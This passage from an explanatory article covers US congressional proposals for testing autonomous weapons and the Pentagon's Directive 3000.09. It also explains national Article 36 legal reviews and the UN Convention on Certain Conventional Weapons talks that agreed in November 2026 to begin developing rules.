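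The bill's weakness is in who would do the testing. It would make the test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The bill would also give its proposed drone command what a committee staff member called "some test and evaluation authorities", according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The test office could end up with the responsibility while the drone command ran most of the tests.

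The House Armed Services Committee's version is less detailed, with one section on deploying AI models rapidly and another on updating the autonomy policy. Liang says it covers many of the same issues as the Senate's but leaves more to the Pentagon. POGO noted in September that negotiators might have to work from the Senate committee's text because the Senate had failed to bring its bill to the floor. The senior review will remain a department policy unless the final act includes the Senate's language.

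### Legal reviews and the UN talks

Most other countries have no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, but many have a duty to review new weapons for legality. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review before development and another before fielding.

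A legal review has a different purpose from a test. Lawyers assess, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military target and limit its effects. They can usually tell from a rifle's design, but for a drone that chooses its own targets they need its error rates. Their answer therefore covers only the conditions and the software version that the testers tried.

Each state conducts its own Article 36 review. The article creates no international body to check the work and doesn't require states to publish their conclusions. Two governments could examine the same drone and reach opposite conclusions without knowing what evidence the other used. As in the Pentagon's senior review, the people who decide work for the government that wants the weapon.

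Countries have discussed common rules since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries that want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but the United States does not support one. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

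The experts could agree on what a state must test, what records it must keep and when a software change requires a new review. Agreeing on an outside inspector would be much harder, because no government wants a rival to see how its weapons recognise targets or how an enemy might fool them. The convention also works by consensus, so a single country can keep inspection out of the text.
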